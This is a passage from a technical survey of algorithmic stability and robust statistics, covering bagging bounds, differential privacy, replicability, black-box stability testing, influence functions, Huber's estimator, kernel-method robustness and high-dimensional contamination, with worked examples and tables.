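With 500 examples and bags of 250, the right-hand side is 0.0005. For t = 0.1 this gives q = 0.05, so at most 25 of the 500 examples can each move a given prediction by more than 0.1. With 10,000 examples and bags of 5,000 the bound is still 25, because for half-size bags it is about 1/(4t²) at any sample size.

The proof relies on the fact that a single number between 0 and 1 cannot be strongly correlated with many nearly independent events. It fixes the sample and the test point and treats the bag as random. Let Y, which lies between 0 and 1, be the prediction after training on the bag. The bagged prediction is the average of Y over all bags, and deleting example i replaces this with the average over the bags that do not contain i. The deletion therefore changes the bagged prediction only to the extent that Y is correlated with the absence of i. Suppose deleting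 any one of K examples moves the bagged prediction by more than t. Let W count how many of these K examples are absent from the bag, with a minus sign for those whose absence lowers the prediction. Then the covariance of Y and W is at least Kt(1 − p). It is also at most the product of their standard deviations, which are at most ½ for Y and √(Kp(1 − p)n/(n − 1)) for W. Solving for K/n gives the bound.

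In practice nobody can train on every possible bag, but with 10,000 random bags the guarantee still holds if 0.035 is added to t and 0.01 to q. Soloff and colleagues constructed a base algorithm, similar to the majority vote, for which the bound is tight up to a factor of about 3.

This notion is weaker than uniform stability because it allows a few influential examples at each test point. The earlier rule that predicts 1 only at its training inputs illustrates this when every label is 1. Bagging this rule with p = ½ gives a prediction of ½ at each training input, and deleting a training example lowers the prediction at its input to 0. Under absolute loss, the bagged rule has an empirical risk of ½ and a risk of 1. Bagging therefore supports the leave-one-out estimate of the risk but does not guarantee a small generalisation gap.

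Deleting one data point changes a bagged prediction by at most p = m/n, the fraction of the data in each bag. If each bag contains only 1% of the data, the worst-case change is therefore at most 0.01, but the base predictor is less accurate. *Stable Policy Learning* (2026) finds the same factor for bagged rules that decide whom to treat, and shows that it is the best possible in the worst case.

Barber and Samworth extend the theory to any method that averages over random alterations of the data, such as added noise, and to any kind of change. For a fixed change from Z to Z′, the averaged output moves by at most the total variation distance between the altered versions of Z and those of Z′. For half-size bags and a deleted example, this distance is ½, because half the bags contain the example. The bound is much smaller when the change is random, because no base algorithm can respond strongly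 to all the possible changes. With 500 examples, the root mean square change over deletions is at most 0.022. *Feature Bagging Provides Stability* (Ma and Sun, 2026) applies the idea to the inputs. Training each predictor on a random subset of the features makes the average less sensitive to the removal of any one feature.

### Classifiers whose top label flips

Averaging does not help if a classifier then rounds the average. In the example above, 0.54 becomes the label 1 and 0.46 becomes the label 0, so one replacement still flips the answer. *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax* (Soloff, Barber and Willett, 2024) solves this by letting the classifier return a set of labels when the choice is close.

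Their rule, the inflated argmax, starts from a vector of scores, one for each label. It includes a label if moving the vector by less than t could make that label's score exceed all the others by at least t/√2. With two labels, it returns both when their scores differ by less than t/√2. They proved that any two score vectors less than t apart give sets that share at least one label. For t = 0.06, the scores 0.54 and 0.46 give only the label 1. Deleting a one changes both scores to 0.50, which gives both labels, so the two sets share the label 1.

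For a bagged classifier with L labels, the share of deletions that lead to sets with no common label is at most

(1 − 1/L) p / ((n − 1)(1 − p) t²).

Soloff and colleagues tested the method on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of ten types of clothing. With 60,000 training images, half-size bags and t = 0.05, the bound is 0.6%. They measured instability by deleting each of 500 randomly chosen training images in turn. The last column shows the worst result for any of 10,000 test images.

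| Method | Correct single label | Average number of labels | Worst share of incompatible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, top label | 87.9% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| One network, inflated argmax | 87.3% | 1.015 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 bags, top label | 89.3% | 1.000 | 0.966 |
| 1,000 bags, inflated argmax | 88.6% | 1.018 | 0.000 |

Both steps are necessary, and together they have little downside. Sharing one label is a weak requirement, since a classifier could meet it by always returning all ten labels. But among rules that treat the labels alike, always include the top one and give the same guarantee, the inflated argmax returns a single label at least as often as any other. *Stabilizing black-box model selection with the inflated argmax* (2024) treats each candidate model as a label, so an analyst gets several models when the data do not clearly favour one.

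### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect the distribution of the output. A randomised algorithm A is (a, b)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring samples S and S′ and every set E of possible outputs,

P(A(S) ∈ E) ≤ eᵃ P(A(S′) ∈ E) + b.

(Papers on privacy write ε and δ for a and b.) Uniform stability follows directly. The expected value of a loss between 0 and M is the integral, over u from 0 to M, of the probability that the loss exceeds u. Applying the definition to each of these events gives

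E ℓ(A(S), z) ≤ eᵃ E ℓ(A(S′), z) + bM,

and therefore γ ≤ M(eᵃ − 1 + b). For a = 0.1, b = 0 and M = 1, this is 0.105.

We can make the majority vote private by adding noise to the number of ones before comparing it with 50.5. If the noise has a density proportional to e^(−a|u|), shifting the count by 1 changes the noisy count's density at any value by a factor of at most eᵃ, so the vote is (a, 0)-private. With a = 0.1 and 51 ones, the vote returns 1 with probability 0.524. If a one is replaced with a zero, this probability falls to 0.476, so the expected absolute loss changes by only 0.049.

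The noise also affects votes that are not close. With 61 ones out of 101, the private vote returns the minority label with probability 0.17. With 10,001 labels in the same proportions, this practically never happens, so privacy here requires more data.

For privacy to protect individual records, the parameter b has to be much smaller than 1/n. For example, training on a random 1% of the sample is (0, 0.01)-private, so γ is at most 0.01, but the algorithm could still publish the records it picked. Barber and Samworth conclude that, for bagging, stability bounds derived from privacy are much looser than their own.

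### Using the same data repeatedly

Suppose 1,000 test examples have fair coin flips as labels, and an analyst tries 1,000 rules that guess at random. The analyst reverses every rule that is right on less than half of the examples, then combines all the rules by majority vote. The vote is right on about 79% of the same examples but on only 50% of new ones. This happens because the vote combines the very small amounts of information about the data that the analyst learned from each accuracy check.

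Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), proposed that analysts get their answers through a private mechanism. Anything computed from a private output is equally private. Several private answers are also private together, though for k answers a grows by a factor of at most k, or only about √k if b increases slightly. The whole analysis is therefore private, however the analyst chose each question, and the argument that swaps a training example with a fresh one bounds its expected gap. This means an analyst can use a private mechanism to choose λ on the training sample and still have a valid bound.

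Their efficient method needs a sample that grows with the square root of the number of questions, which is nearly the best any efficient method can do for arbitrary averages. Answering 10,000 questions therefore takes about 100 times as much data as answering one, whereas using new data for each question would take 10,000 times as much. If the analyst fixes all the questions in advance, the sample needs to grow only with the logarithm of their number. According to *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026), the best method depends largely on the number of rounds in which new questions build on earlier answers.

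Another method by Dwork and colleagues, from *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), protects a holdout set, data set aside for checking results. The analyst may use the training data freely but can query the holdout set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. When the analyst asks for an average, Thresholdout returns the average on the training data if it is close to the average on the holdout set. Otherwise it returns the holdout average with added noise. Thresholdout can give only a limited number of these noisy answers, but only questions on which the analyst has overfitted use them up.

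### Replicability

Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, consider a much larger change, in which a new sample from P replaces the entire old one. An algorithm is replicable if two runs on independent samples, with the same internal random choices, return exactly the same predictor with high probability. (The 2022 paper used the word "reproducible", and its authors later changed the term.)

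For example, two teams each estimate the mean of a quantity in [0,1] from 10,000 observations. Their results differ by at most about 0.006 on average, but are almost never equal. To make them equal more often, both teams can round to a grid with spacing 0.1 and use a shared random number to set its position. The rounded results then differ only if a boundary between two grid cells falls between the two means, which has a probability of at most about 6%. Rounding adds an error of up to 0.05, ten times the largest possible standard error of the mean.

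With a fixed grid, the true mean might lie exactly on a boundary, and the teams would then disagree half the time. *Replicability and stability in learning* (Chase, Moran and Yehudayoff, 2023) shows that replicable algorithms must be randomised except in trivial cases.

The fixed grid still has a weaker property, global stability, which Bun, Livni and Moran defined in *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020). An algorithm has this property if, without shared random choices, it produces some particular output h with probability at least η. For the fixed grid, η is about ½. Impagliazzo and colleagues show how to raise any replicable algorithm's probability of agreement as close to 1 as desired, but Chase and colleagues prove that η cannot get close to 1 for many learning tasks.

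Even a small η implies low risk if the algorithm always fits its training data perfectly. Under a loss of 0 or 1, a predictor h with risk R fits n random examples perfectly with probability (1 − R)ⁿ. This probability must be at least η, so R is at most log(1/η)/n. For η = 0.01 and n = 1,000, the risk of h is below 0.005.

### Thresholds that no private or replicable algorithm can learn

Suppose labels are 1 for inputs at or above an unknown threshold c and 0 below it. A simple algorithm places its threshold at the smallest training input with label 1. It is wrong about a fresh input only if the input has label 1 and is smaller than every training input with label 1. With n training examples, the probability of this is at most 1/(n + 1) by symmetry. With 999 examples, the expected risk is therefore at most 0.001 for any distribution of inputs.

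No replicable algorithm can learn this class when inputs may be any real numbers. Suppose an algorithm uses n examples and a fixed number of random bits. Ramsey's theorem is, roughly, that any large enough structure contains a large regular part. Here it gives a large set of inputs on which, for every setting of the random bits, the prediction at x depends only on the labels and on how x ranks among the training inputs. On this set, the predictor can switch between 0 and 1 only at a training input. Let P be uniform on the set, with c in the middle. An accurate predictor must switch somewhere, but two independent samples from a large set probably share no inputs, so the predictors trained on them switch at different places and are not equal.

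The failure concerns exact agreement. On average, two runs of the simple algorithm, each on 999 examples, disagree on at most 0.2% of fresh inputs. *Approximate Replicability in Learning* (2025) studies weaker requirements, such as agreement on most inputs.

The general condition comes from online learning, in which a learner predicts labels one at a time. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on any learner while keeping all the labels consistent with at least one candidate in the class. *New Lower Bounds for Private PAC Learning* (2026) shows that this number is log₂(N + 1), rounded down, for thresholds on N points. The adversary asks about a point in the middle of the remaining range and declares the prediction wrong, so each mistake only halves the possibilities. With 1,023 points the adversary can force 10 mistakes, and on the real line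 it can force any number.

Replicable algorithms can learn a class exactly when the class has finite Littlestone dimension, and the same is true of private algorithms. Noga Alon and colleagues proved that private learning requires this condition, and Bun, Livni and Moran used global stability to prove that it is sufficient. Their learner runs a globally stable algorithm on many separate samples, counts how often each predictor appears, and uses noisy versions of these counts to choose a frequent one to release. Replacing one example affects only one run, so the result is private. Mark Bun and colleagues, in *Stability is Stable* (2023), converted private algorithms into replicable ones and back for a broad class of statistical problems. Converting a private algorithm into a replicable one may be slow, because under standard cryptographic assumptions some problems have fast private algorithms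 but no fast replicable ones.

Uniform stability is a weaker requirement. Running the simple threshold algorithm on 100 examples chosen at random from 10,000 gives γ ≤ 0.01 and an expected risk below 0.01, even on the real line.

Recent work has determined how many examples private learning requires in the worst case. In *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes* (2026), Moran and Yan prove that order d log d examples are enough to privately learn a class of Littlestone dimension d, with the accuracy and privacy parameters fixed. For thresholds, the known lower bound grows only like the number of times one must take the logarithm of d to get below 1, which is at most 5 for any practical d. Several researchers had conjectured that such slow growth was typical of classes that are easy to learn without privacy.

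*Refuting the Log-Star Conjecture for Private Learning* (Stemmer and Tsfadia, 2026) disproved this in November. It constructs classes that can be learned from a constant number of examples without privacy but need order d log d examples with it. The n examples come from m = d − 2 hidden levels, about n/m from each. An accurate predictor could be used to name an item from one of the levels. Without the examples from a given level, the chance of naming one of its items is at most 1/(m + 1)⁴. For a = 1, each example can raise this chance by a factor of at most about e. The chance must reach order 1/m for at least one level, so n/m must be at least of order log m, which makes n at least of order d log d.

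Requiring an algorithm to be replicable can increase the number of examples it needs. *The Sample Complexity of Replicable Realizable PAC Learning* (2026) gives a problem with a finite class H for which replicable learning needs close to (log |H|)^(3/2) examples, while ordinary learning needs at most order log |H|.

### Testing stability from outside

When an algorithm is too complex to analyse, one might hope to establish its stability by experiment. Kim and Barber (2021), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, study what such tests can achieve. They call an algorithm stable if, with probability at least 1 − q, deleting one of n random examples changes the prediction at a fresh point by at most t. The tester has N labelled examples from P. It can run the algorithm any number of times on resampled, simulated or invented data, choose each run based on earlier ones, and evaluate the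 resulting predictors at any point, but it cannot read the code. The test must be valid without assumptions, which means that for every algorithm and distribution that are unstable together, the probability of declaring stability must be at most α.

A simple test divides the data into N/n separate samples, trains with and without one example on each, and declares stability if few of the predictions change by more than t. Kim and Barber proved that no valid test declares a stable algorithm stable with probability greater than

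α ((1 − q*)/(1 − q))^(N/n),

where q* is the true probability of a change larger than t. The simple test attains this limit when N/n is a whole number and q is not too large. The table shows the limit for a perfectly stable algorithm (q* = 0), with α = 0.05 and q = 0.1.

| N/n | Highest possible probability of declaring stability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.056 |
| 5 | 0.085 |
| 10 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.41 |
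| 29 | 1 |

The proof adds a fault to the algorithm, making its predictions change wildly when it trains on exactly n examples that include y*, a response value that the tester would almost surely never use. It also alters the distribution so that y* is absent from n random examples with probability just below (1 − q)/(1 − q*), which makes the altered algorithm unstable. But y* is absent from all N of the tester's examples with probability close to ((1 − q)/(1 − q*))^(N/n), and in that case the tester sees exactly what it would have seen with the original algorithm. The test may approve the altered algorithm with probability at most α, so it can rarely approve the original. Knowing that the algorithm returns only linear predictors, or even only constants, hardly helps, because the fault is in the training procedure.

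The case N = n is important in practice. A common method for constructing prediction intervals uses leave-one-out errors. It is valid for a stable algorithm if the analyst widens the intervals by t and allows for an extra error probability of 2√q. An analyst who wants to check that the algorithm is stable would usually also want to train it on all the available data, so that N = n, and a test of stability is then hardly better than chance.

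The hidden fault requires a value that the tester never tries. If the data can take only a few values, the tester could try them all. Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, therefore allow finite data spaces and give the tester a budget T, the total number of training examples over all runs. Three limits then apply at once:

- The formula above holds with T/n in place of N/n, because a randomised algorithm may be unstable only for certain random seeds. With a budget of ten full training runs, the limit is 0.14 however much data there is.
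- The original limit, with N/n, still applies approximately if T is much smaller than the number of possible responses. It disappears for labels of 0 and 1.
- A similar limit applies if T is much smaller than the number of possible inputs, but unlabelled examples now count towards N. Even black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels have 2⁷⁸⁴ possible values, so no budget could cover them.

Beyond some point, more computation stops helping, and the tester needs either many times n examples or a data space small enough to search exhaustively. Bagging needs no such test, because the bagged algorithm is guaranteed to be stable and building it requires only the ability to run the original.

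Kim and Barber suggest that a weaker property, stability on the particular data set, may be testable. For a deterministic algorithm and one test point, training once on the full sample and once without each example measures the effect of every deletion exactly. This does not measure stability on other samples or the effect of removing several examples together, which requires a different kind of audit.

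## Influence functions, breakdown points and continuity in robust statistics

Real data sets often contain several wrong values, and some may be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Robust statistics studies how far such errors can move an estimate. Uniform stability compares two samples that differ in one example, whereas Huber and Hampel asked how an estimate responds when the data distribution changes slightly.

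An estimator can be treated as a function T of a distribution. For the mean, T(P) is the expected value of y under P. For the median, T(P) is the point with half the mass of P on either side. Applying T to the empirical distribution of a sample gives the usual estimate, so the same function describes both the estimate and the quantity being estimated.

### Contamination, influence and breakdown

In Huber (1992), *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, a reprint of the 1964 paper, the data come from a contaminated normal distribution. In general, the contamination neighbourhood of P with corrupted share ε contains every distribution of the form

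(1 − ε)P + εH,

where H is arbitrary. Each observation comes from P with probability 1 − ε and from H otherwise. All these distributions are within ε of P in total variation, but their Wasserstein distance from P has no limit, because H can put its mass as far away as it likes.

The influence function measures the effect of a very small contamination at a single point z. If Δ_z is the distribution with all its mass at z, then

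IF(z) = limit of [T((1 − ε)P + εΔ_z) − T(P)]/ε as ε tends to 0.

Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, described it as essentially the first derivative of the estimator.

Contaminating P with mass ε at z changes the mean from μ to (1 − ε)μ + εz, so the influence function of the mean is z − μ, which is unbounded. For the median m, suppose z lies above m and P has density f. The mass below the new median must be ½, and it all comes from P, which now has weight 1 − ε. The mass of P below the new median is therefore ½/(1 − ε), or about ½ + ε/2, so the median moves up by about ε/(2f(m)). Its influence function is 1/(2f(m)) for every z above m and −1/(2f(m)) for every z below. For a standard normal distribution this is about ±1.25, however far z is from m.

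John Tukey's sensitivity curve is the finite-sample version of the influence function. It is n times the change in the estimate when an n-th observation z is added to the other n − 1. For the mean, it equals z minus the mean of the other observations.

The breakdown point is the smallest share of corrupted observations that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean it is zero, since any positive share is enough if the corrupted values are extreme enough. For the median it is ½. If 50 of 101 observations are wrong, the median, which is the 51st in order of size, still lies between the smallest and largest of the 51 correct ones. If 51 are wrong, they can move the median to any value.

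The largest possible shift for a given share ε lies between these two measures. The table compares this shift with the one the influence function predicts, for the median of a standard normal distribution.

| Corrupted share ε | Predicted shift | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.063 | 0.066 |
| 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.140 |
| 0.25 | 0.313 | 0.431 |
| 0.40 | 0.501 | 0.967 |
| 0.50 | 0.627 | unlimited |

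The prediction is good up to about 10% and gives no warning of the breakdown at 50%. Huber (1972), in *The 1972 Wald Lecture Robust Statistics*, counted the influence curve among the heuristic tools of the subject. (The next section covers small corrupted shares in more detail, including estimators for many dimensions and audits that look for influential groups of observations.)

### Huber's compromise between mean and median

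On clean, normally distributed data, the median's variance is about 1.57 times the mean's, so the median needs about 57% more data for the same accuracy. Huber's estimator lies between the two. It minimises the sum of a loss that is r²/2 for residuals r between −c and c, and c|r| − c²/2 outside that range. The slope of this loss is the residual cut off at ±c, so the cut-off residuals add up to zero at the estimate. A very large c gives the mean, and the estimate approaches the median as c shrinks to zero.

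Huber showed how to choose c by treating the problem as a game. The statistician chooses an estimator, and an opponent then chooses the contamination H, which must be symmetric about the true centre. For normal data with a known standard deviation of 1, Huber's estimator has the smallest possible worst-case variance in large samples if c solves

2Φ(c) − 1 + 2φ(c)/c = 1/(1 − ε),

where Φ and φ are the normal distribution function and density. For ε = 0.05 this gives c = 1.40.

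In the proof, the opponent's best choice makes the contaminated density normal in the middle and exponential in the tails, beyond ±c. Huber's estimator is the maximum likelihood estimator for that density, so no other estimator can have a smaller large-sample variance under it. The variance of Huber's estimator is no larger under any other allowed H. The table compares the three estimators, with variances multiplied by n.

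| | Mean | Huber, c = 1.40 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance on clean normal data | 1 | 1.05 | 1.57 |
| Worst variance, 5% symmetric contamination | unlimited | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| Largest influence of one point | unlimited | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| Breakdown point | 0 | ½ | ½ |

Huber's estimator therefore has 5% more variance than the mean on clean data, but it limits the damage from wrong values. The theorem's weakness is that it assumes symmetry. If all the wrong values are on one side, they also cause a bias, which more data cannot remove. With 5% contamination, this bias can reach about 0.088 for Huber's estimator, which exceeds its standard error once n is above about 160. The median's bias is at most 0.066, and no estimator that shifts along with the data can guarantee a smaller bias.

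### Continuity and the Prokhorov distance

In *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness*, Hampel asked for less than a minimax theorem but applied the requirement to any estimator. Nearby distributions of the data should give nearby distributions of the estimate. The definition measures both kinds of nearness with the Prokhorov distance. This is the smallest t such that, for every set A,

P(A) ≤ Q(A^t) + t,

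where A^t contains all points within t of A. By a theorem of Volker Strassen, it can also be defined with couplings, like the total variation and Wasserstein distances. It is the smallest t for which some transport plan moves at most a share t of the mass further than t.

Hable and Christmann (2009), in *Qualitative Robustness of Support Vector Machines*, explain that this distance allows for both small errors in many observations and large errors in a few. Moving every observation by 0.01 changes the distribution by at most 0.01 in this distance, although the total variation distance may be 1. Moving 1% of the observations by a million also changes it by at most 0.01, although the Wasserstein distance is 10,000.

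An estimator is qualitatively robust at P if for every r > 0 there is a t > 0 such that, for every sample size and every Q within t of P, the distribution of the estimate under Q is within r of its distribution under P.

The same t must work for all n, because any estimator that depends continuously on the observations, including the mean, passes the test for a single fixed n. Suppose P is standard normal, and Q moves 0.1% of the mass to the value 10,000. Only about 1% of samples of ten observations contain that value, so the distribution of the sample mean hardly changes. Nearly all samples of 10,000 observations contain it several times, and the sample mean is centred near 10 instead of 0.

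Hampel proved that an estimator is qualitatively robust if T is weakly continuous, meaning that T(Q) approaches T(P) whenever the Prokhorov distance between Q and P tends to zero. The empirical distribution of a large sample from Q is probably close to Q. If Q is close to P, the empirical distribution is probably close to P too, so the estimate is probably close to T(P). The same is true of a sample from P. The sample size needed does not depend on Q, because empirical distributions on the real line converge in Prokhorov distance uniformly over all distributions. For small samples, one can pair the observations from P and Q so that, with high probability, the two observations in every pair are close. The two estimates are then close as well, because the estimator is continuous in the data.

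The converse holds for estimators that converge to T(Q) under every Q near P. If T is not weakly continuous at P, some distributions Q arbitrarily close to P have T(Q) far from T(P). The estimates under P and Q then converge to different values as n grows, so the estimator is not qualitatively robust. Weak continuity is therefore nearly equivalent to qualitative robustness.

The mean is not weakly continuous on the real line, as the example shows, but the median is weakly continuous at every distribution where it is unique. If half the mass is at 0 and half at 1, moving a tiny amount of mass from one point to the other makes the point that gains mass the median, so the median is not robust at that distribution.

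### The cost of ignoring tails

Two distributions can be close in Prokhorov distance and have completely different tails, so an estimator that is robust in Hampel's sense must be insensitive to the tails. This is a serious fault for some purposes, such as estimating financial risk. *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures* (Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle, 2012) discusses such estimates. Value at Risk, a quantile of the losses, is essentially robust by Hampel's definition, but a bank that relied on it alone would miss a small chance of ruin. The expected loss and the average of the worst losses are not robust by that definition.

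Krätschmer and colleagues measure robustness on a scale instead of classifying estimators as robust or not. They add a second term to the Prokhorov distance, the difference between the averages of |y|^p under P and Q, and ask which p makes an estimator robust. They restrict the comparison to sets of distributions whose tails are uniformly controlled. The index of robustness is 1/p for the smallest p that works. It is 1 for the expected loss and the average of the worst losses, and ½ for a risk measure based on the squared shortfall below the mean.

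For p ≥ 1, convergence in this new distance is equivalent to convergence in the p-Wasserstein distance Wₚ. The mean is therefore robust to changes in the data measured by W₁, which also follows from Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality.

Restricting the data can have the same effect as changing the distance. According to *Domains of weak continuity of statistical functionals* (2015), an estimator that is continuous only under a stricter notion of convergence than weak convergence is still robust on any set of distributions where the two notions coincide. The simplest case is the set of distributions on [0,1]. If two of them are at Prokhorov distance t, one can be turned into the other by moving at most a share t of the mass further than t. No mass can move further than 1, so the average distance moved is at most 2t, and the mean changes by at most 2t.

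### Kernel methods with bounded influence

The same definitions apply when the estimate is a function. Christmann and Steinwart (2007), in *Consistency and robustness of kernel-based regression in convex risk minimization*, let T(P) be the function f that minimises the expected loss under P plus λ‖f‖². For a convex loss with two derivatives and a bounded, continuous kernel, they proved that the influence of an example z = (x, y) is

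IF(z) = A − ℓ′(y, f(x)) · S⁻¹k_x.

Here ℓ′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction, k_x is the function k(·, x), S is the second derivative of the regularised risk, and A does not depend on z.

The example enters the formula through the slope ℓ′, which measures how unusual the response is, and through k_x, which depends only on the input. Suppose |ℓ′| is at most σ and k(x, x) is at most κ². The penalty makes S at least 2λ, so each of the two terms in the formula has norm at most σκ/(2λ), and the influence is at most σκ/λ. With the Gaussian kernel and unbounded responses, the logistic loss for regression meets these conditions, but the squared loss does not because its slope grows with the residual.

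Losses with kinks, such as the absolute loss, have no second derivative, but a bound is still available. Christmann and Steinwart proved that the sensitivity curve is at most 2σκ/λ for every convex loss of this kind that depends only on the residual. The derivation for neighbouring samples in the section on uniform stability gives half of that. Applied to two distributions P and Q instead of two samples, it shows that

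‖f_P − f_Q‖ ≤ (σκ/λ) · (total variation distance between P and Q).

For one replaced example out of n, the distance is at most 1/n, which gives the earlier bound σκ/(λn). With σ = κ = 1 and λ = 0.1, corrupting 1% of the data moves any prediction by at most 0.1. For these methods, the same inequality gives both uniform stability and bounded influence. (Christmann, Xiang and Zhou (2017), in *Total stability of kernel methods*, also let λ and the kernel change, as a later section explains.)

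*Quantitative Robustness of Localized Support Vector Machines* (2019) points out that an analyst can check the conditions for bounded influence without knowing anything about P. It also extends the result to predictors that combine separate fits on different regions of the input space.

Christmann and Steinwart illustrated the two factors with 101 simulated points on a noisy straight line, with inputs from −5 to 5. Squared loss and a loss that grows linearly gave almost the same curve. Moving one point to x = −2, y = 100 distorted the squared-loss curve much more than the other. Adding up to three points at x = 100, y = 0 had a large effect on a linear predictor even with the linearly growing loss, because the linear kernel is unbounded. With the Gaussian kernel, the predictions were stable. But no choice of loss makes predictions reliable near x = 100, where one or two added points are the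 only data.

A bounded influence function can also mean that a method makes little use of the data. With σ = κ = 1 and λ = 0.1, the method never predicts more than 5, even if all the responses are near 1,000. Its breakdown point is uninformative because no data can move the predictions arbitrarily far.

For a kernel method to learn the best predictor, λ must shrink as n grows, but the method then loses its robustness. Hable and Christmann proved that kernel methods with a bounded, continuous kernel and a convex loss that changes at a bounded rate are qualitatively robust for any fixed λ, but not if λ tends to zero. Suppose every example has input x₀ and response 0, so the fitted function is always 0. Now let a tiny share of examples have another input x₁ and response 1. With enough data and a small enough λ, the method predicts about 1 at x₁, however small the share is. The new examples might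 be errors or a rare kind of case, as in the earlier argument about memorisation, and a method that eventually learns every rare case must also learn such errors.

### Noise in all the training data

Contamination affects a share of the examples, but measurement error may affect all of them. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2020), in *Statistical Robustness of Empirical Risks in Machine Learning*, suppose that the whole training sample comes from Q instead of P. They track the minimum regularised empirical risk over candidates f with norm at most β, which estimates the best achievable risk.

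Their simplest bound applies when the loss of every candidate changes by at most the distance between two examples. For every sample size n and every λ,

W₁(distribution of the lowest value under P, the same under Q) ≤ W₁(P, Q).

To prove this, we draw n independent pairs (zᵢ, zᵢ′) from the optimal coupling of P and Q. For each candidate, the empirical risks on the two samples differ by at most the average distance between zᵢ and zᵢ′, and the penalty is the same for both. The lowest penalized risks therefore differ by at most that average, whose expectation is W₁(P, Q). If measurement errors change the responses by 0.01 on average, the distribution of the lowest penalized risk under absolute loss moves by at most 0.01.

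For squared loss on unbounded data, the slope of the loss grows with the size of the example. Guo and colleagues then use the Fortet–Mourier distance, which gives more weight to movements far from the origin. For functions f that satisfy

|f(z) − f(z′)| ≤ max(1, ‖z‖, ‖z′‖)^(p−1) · ‖z − z′‖,

it is the largest difference between the averages of f under P and under Q. With a linear or Gaussian kernel, p = 2 is enough. With a polynomial kernel of even degree d, they need p = 2d.

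These exponents show why one must control the tails of the loss, the kernel and the data together. A candidate of norm at most β can predict a value as large as β√k(x, x) at the input x. Suppose β = 1, the true response is 0, and 0.1% of the examples move to x = 10. The table shows how much these examples can contribute to a candidate's risk under squared loss.

| Kernel | k(x, x) at x = 10 | Largest contribution to the risk |
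|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 | 0.001 |
| Linear, xx′ | 100 | 0.1 |
| Polynomial, (xx′ + 1)² | 10,201 | 10.2 |

Guo and colleagues prove that the best achievable risk changes only slightly when the distribution moves a small Prokhorov distance and the average of an upper bound on all the candidates' losses changes little. For squared loss, this bound is of order y² + β²k(x, x). The Gaussian kernel therefore requires only a finite average of y², while a polynomial kernel of degree d also requires a finite average of ‖x‖^(2d). A higher degree gives a richer set of candidates, but the guarantee then covers fewer distributions. If all the data lie in a bounded region, the guarantee covers every distribution.

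The lowest risk can be sensitive to outliers even when the predictor is not, because the risk is a mean of losses. Suppose all responses are 0, and 1% of them then move to a positive value t. Under absolute loss the best prediction is still the median, 0, but the lowest risk rises from 0 to 0.01t, which grows without bound as t increases. Christmann and Steinwart suggest minimising the median of the losses instead of their mean, which they expect to be more robust but harder to compute.

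A small change in risk can allow a larger change in the predictor. A risk is typically flat near its minimum, so changing the risk by t may move the minimiser by about √t. Guo and colleagues obtained only a bound of this square-root form for the predictor. In *Statistical Robustness of Kernel Learning Estimator with Respect to Data Perturbation*, Zhang, Xu and Sun (2024) proved a bound proportional to the Wasserstein-1 distance for differentiable losses under further conditions. They stress that such results require the noisy examples to be independent draws from one distribution, which may be false when a few observations are badly wrong.

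### Why the median is robust but unstable

The median has a breakdown point of ½, but its γ under absolute loss is 1, because changing a single 1 to a 0 in a sample of 50 zeros and 51 ones moves the median from 1 to 0.

Both statements are true because they concern different worst cases. The breakdown point depends on whether wrong observations can push the estimate arbitrarily far while the correct observations stay fixed. A jump from one correct value to another does not count, however large. The value of γ depends on the largest change in loss over all samples, including those with a wide gap in the middle.

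The mean has the opposite strengths. Its γ is small for values in [0,1] only because the interval is bounded. If someone enters one of 101 heights as 1,700 instead of 170 centimetres, the mean rises by about 15 centimetres, and a larger error could move it by any amount. Either error moves the median at most to the next height in order.

The influence function reflects the median's instability when evaluated at the right distribution. It equals ±1/(2f(m)), where f(m) is the density at the median, so it grows without limit as that density falls to zero. There is no density between the zeros and the ones. For 101 draws from a standard normal distribution, by contrast, moving one observation from below the median to above it typically shifts the median by only about 0.025. A bounded influence function at one distribution therefore does not imply uniform stability, which must hold for every sample.

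An estimator can have a high breakdown point and also change little when one observation is replaced. Huber's estimator with c = 0.5 does both for data that should lie in [0,1]. With 50 zeros and 51 ones, changing a one to a zero moves the estimate only from 0.51 to 0.49. For any 101 values in [0,1], replacing one of them with any number moves the estimate by at most 0.02. The replacement changes the sum of the cut-off residuals by at most 1, and at least 50 observations are within 0.5 of the estimate, so shifting the estimate by 1/50 is enough to bring the sum back to zero. The breakdown point is ½ for both c = 0.5 and c = 0.1, but with c = 0.1 the estimate in the example jumps from 0.90 to 0.10, because no observation is within 0.1 of the values in between.

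## Removing or corrupting a small share of the data

The median and Huber's estimator can estimate a single number reliably despite a few wrong values, but an example in a modern data set may consist of thousands of numbers. Suppose clean examples are points in d dimensions, drawn from a normal distribution with an unknown mean μ and variance 1 in every direction. An adversary inspects the sample and replaces a share ε of it with arbitrary points. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, call this the strong contamination model. Huber's adversary was weaker because it could add bad observations but not see or remove good ones.

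### Why medians fail in high dimension

Let d = 400, μ = 0 and ε = 0.05, and suppose the adversary puts every corrupted example at the point (1, 1, …, 1). This point is √400 = 20 away from the mean. A typical clean example is about as far away, because its squared distance is the sum of 400 squares that average 1. The corrupted examples therefore do not stand out by their distance or by their value in any one coordinate.

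In a large sample, the usual estimators have these errors:

| Estimator | Error with d = 400 | Error with d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| Median of each coordinate | 1.32 | 6.6 |
| Geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the examples | 1.05 | 5.3 |

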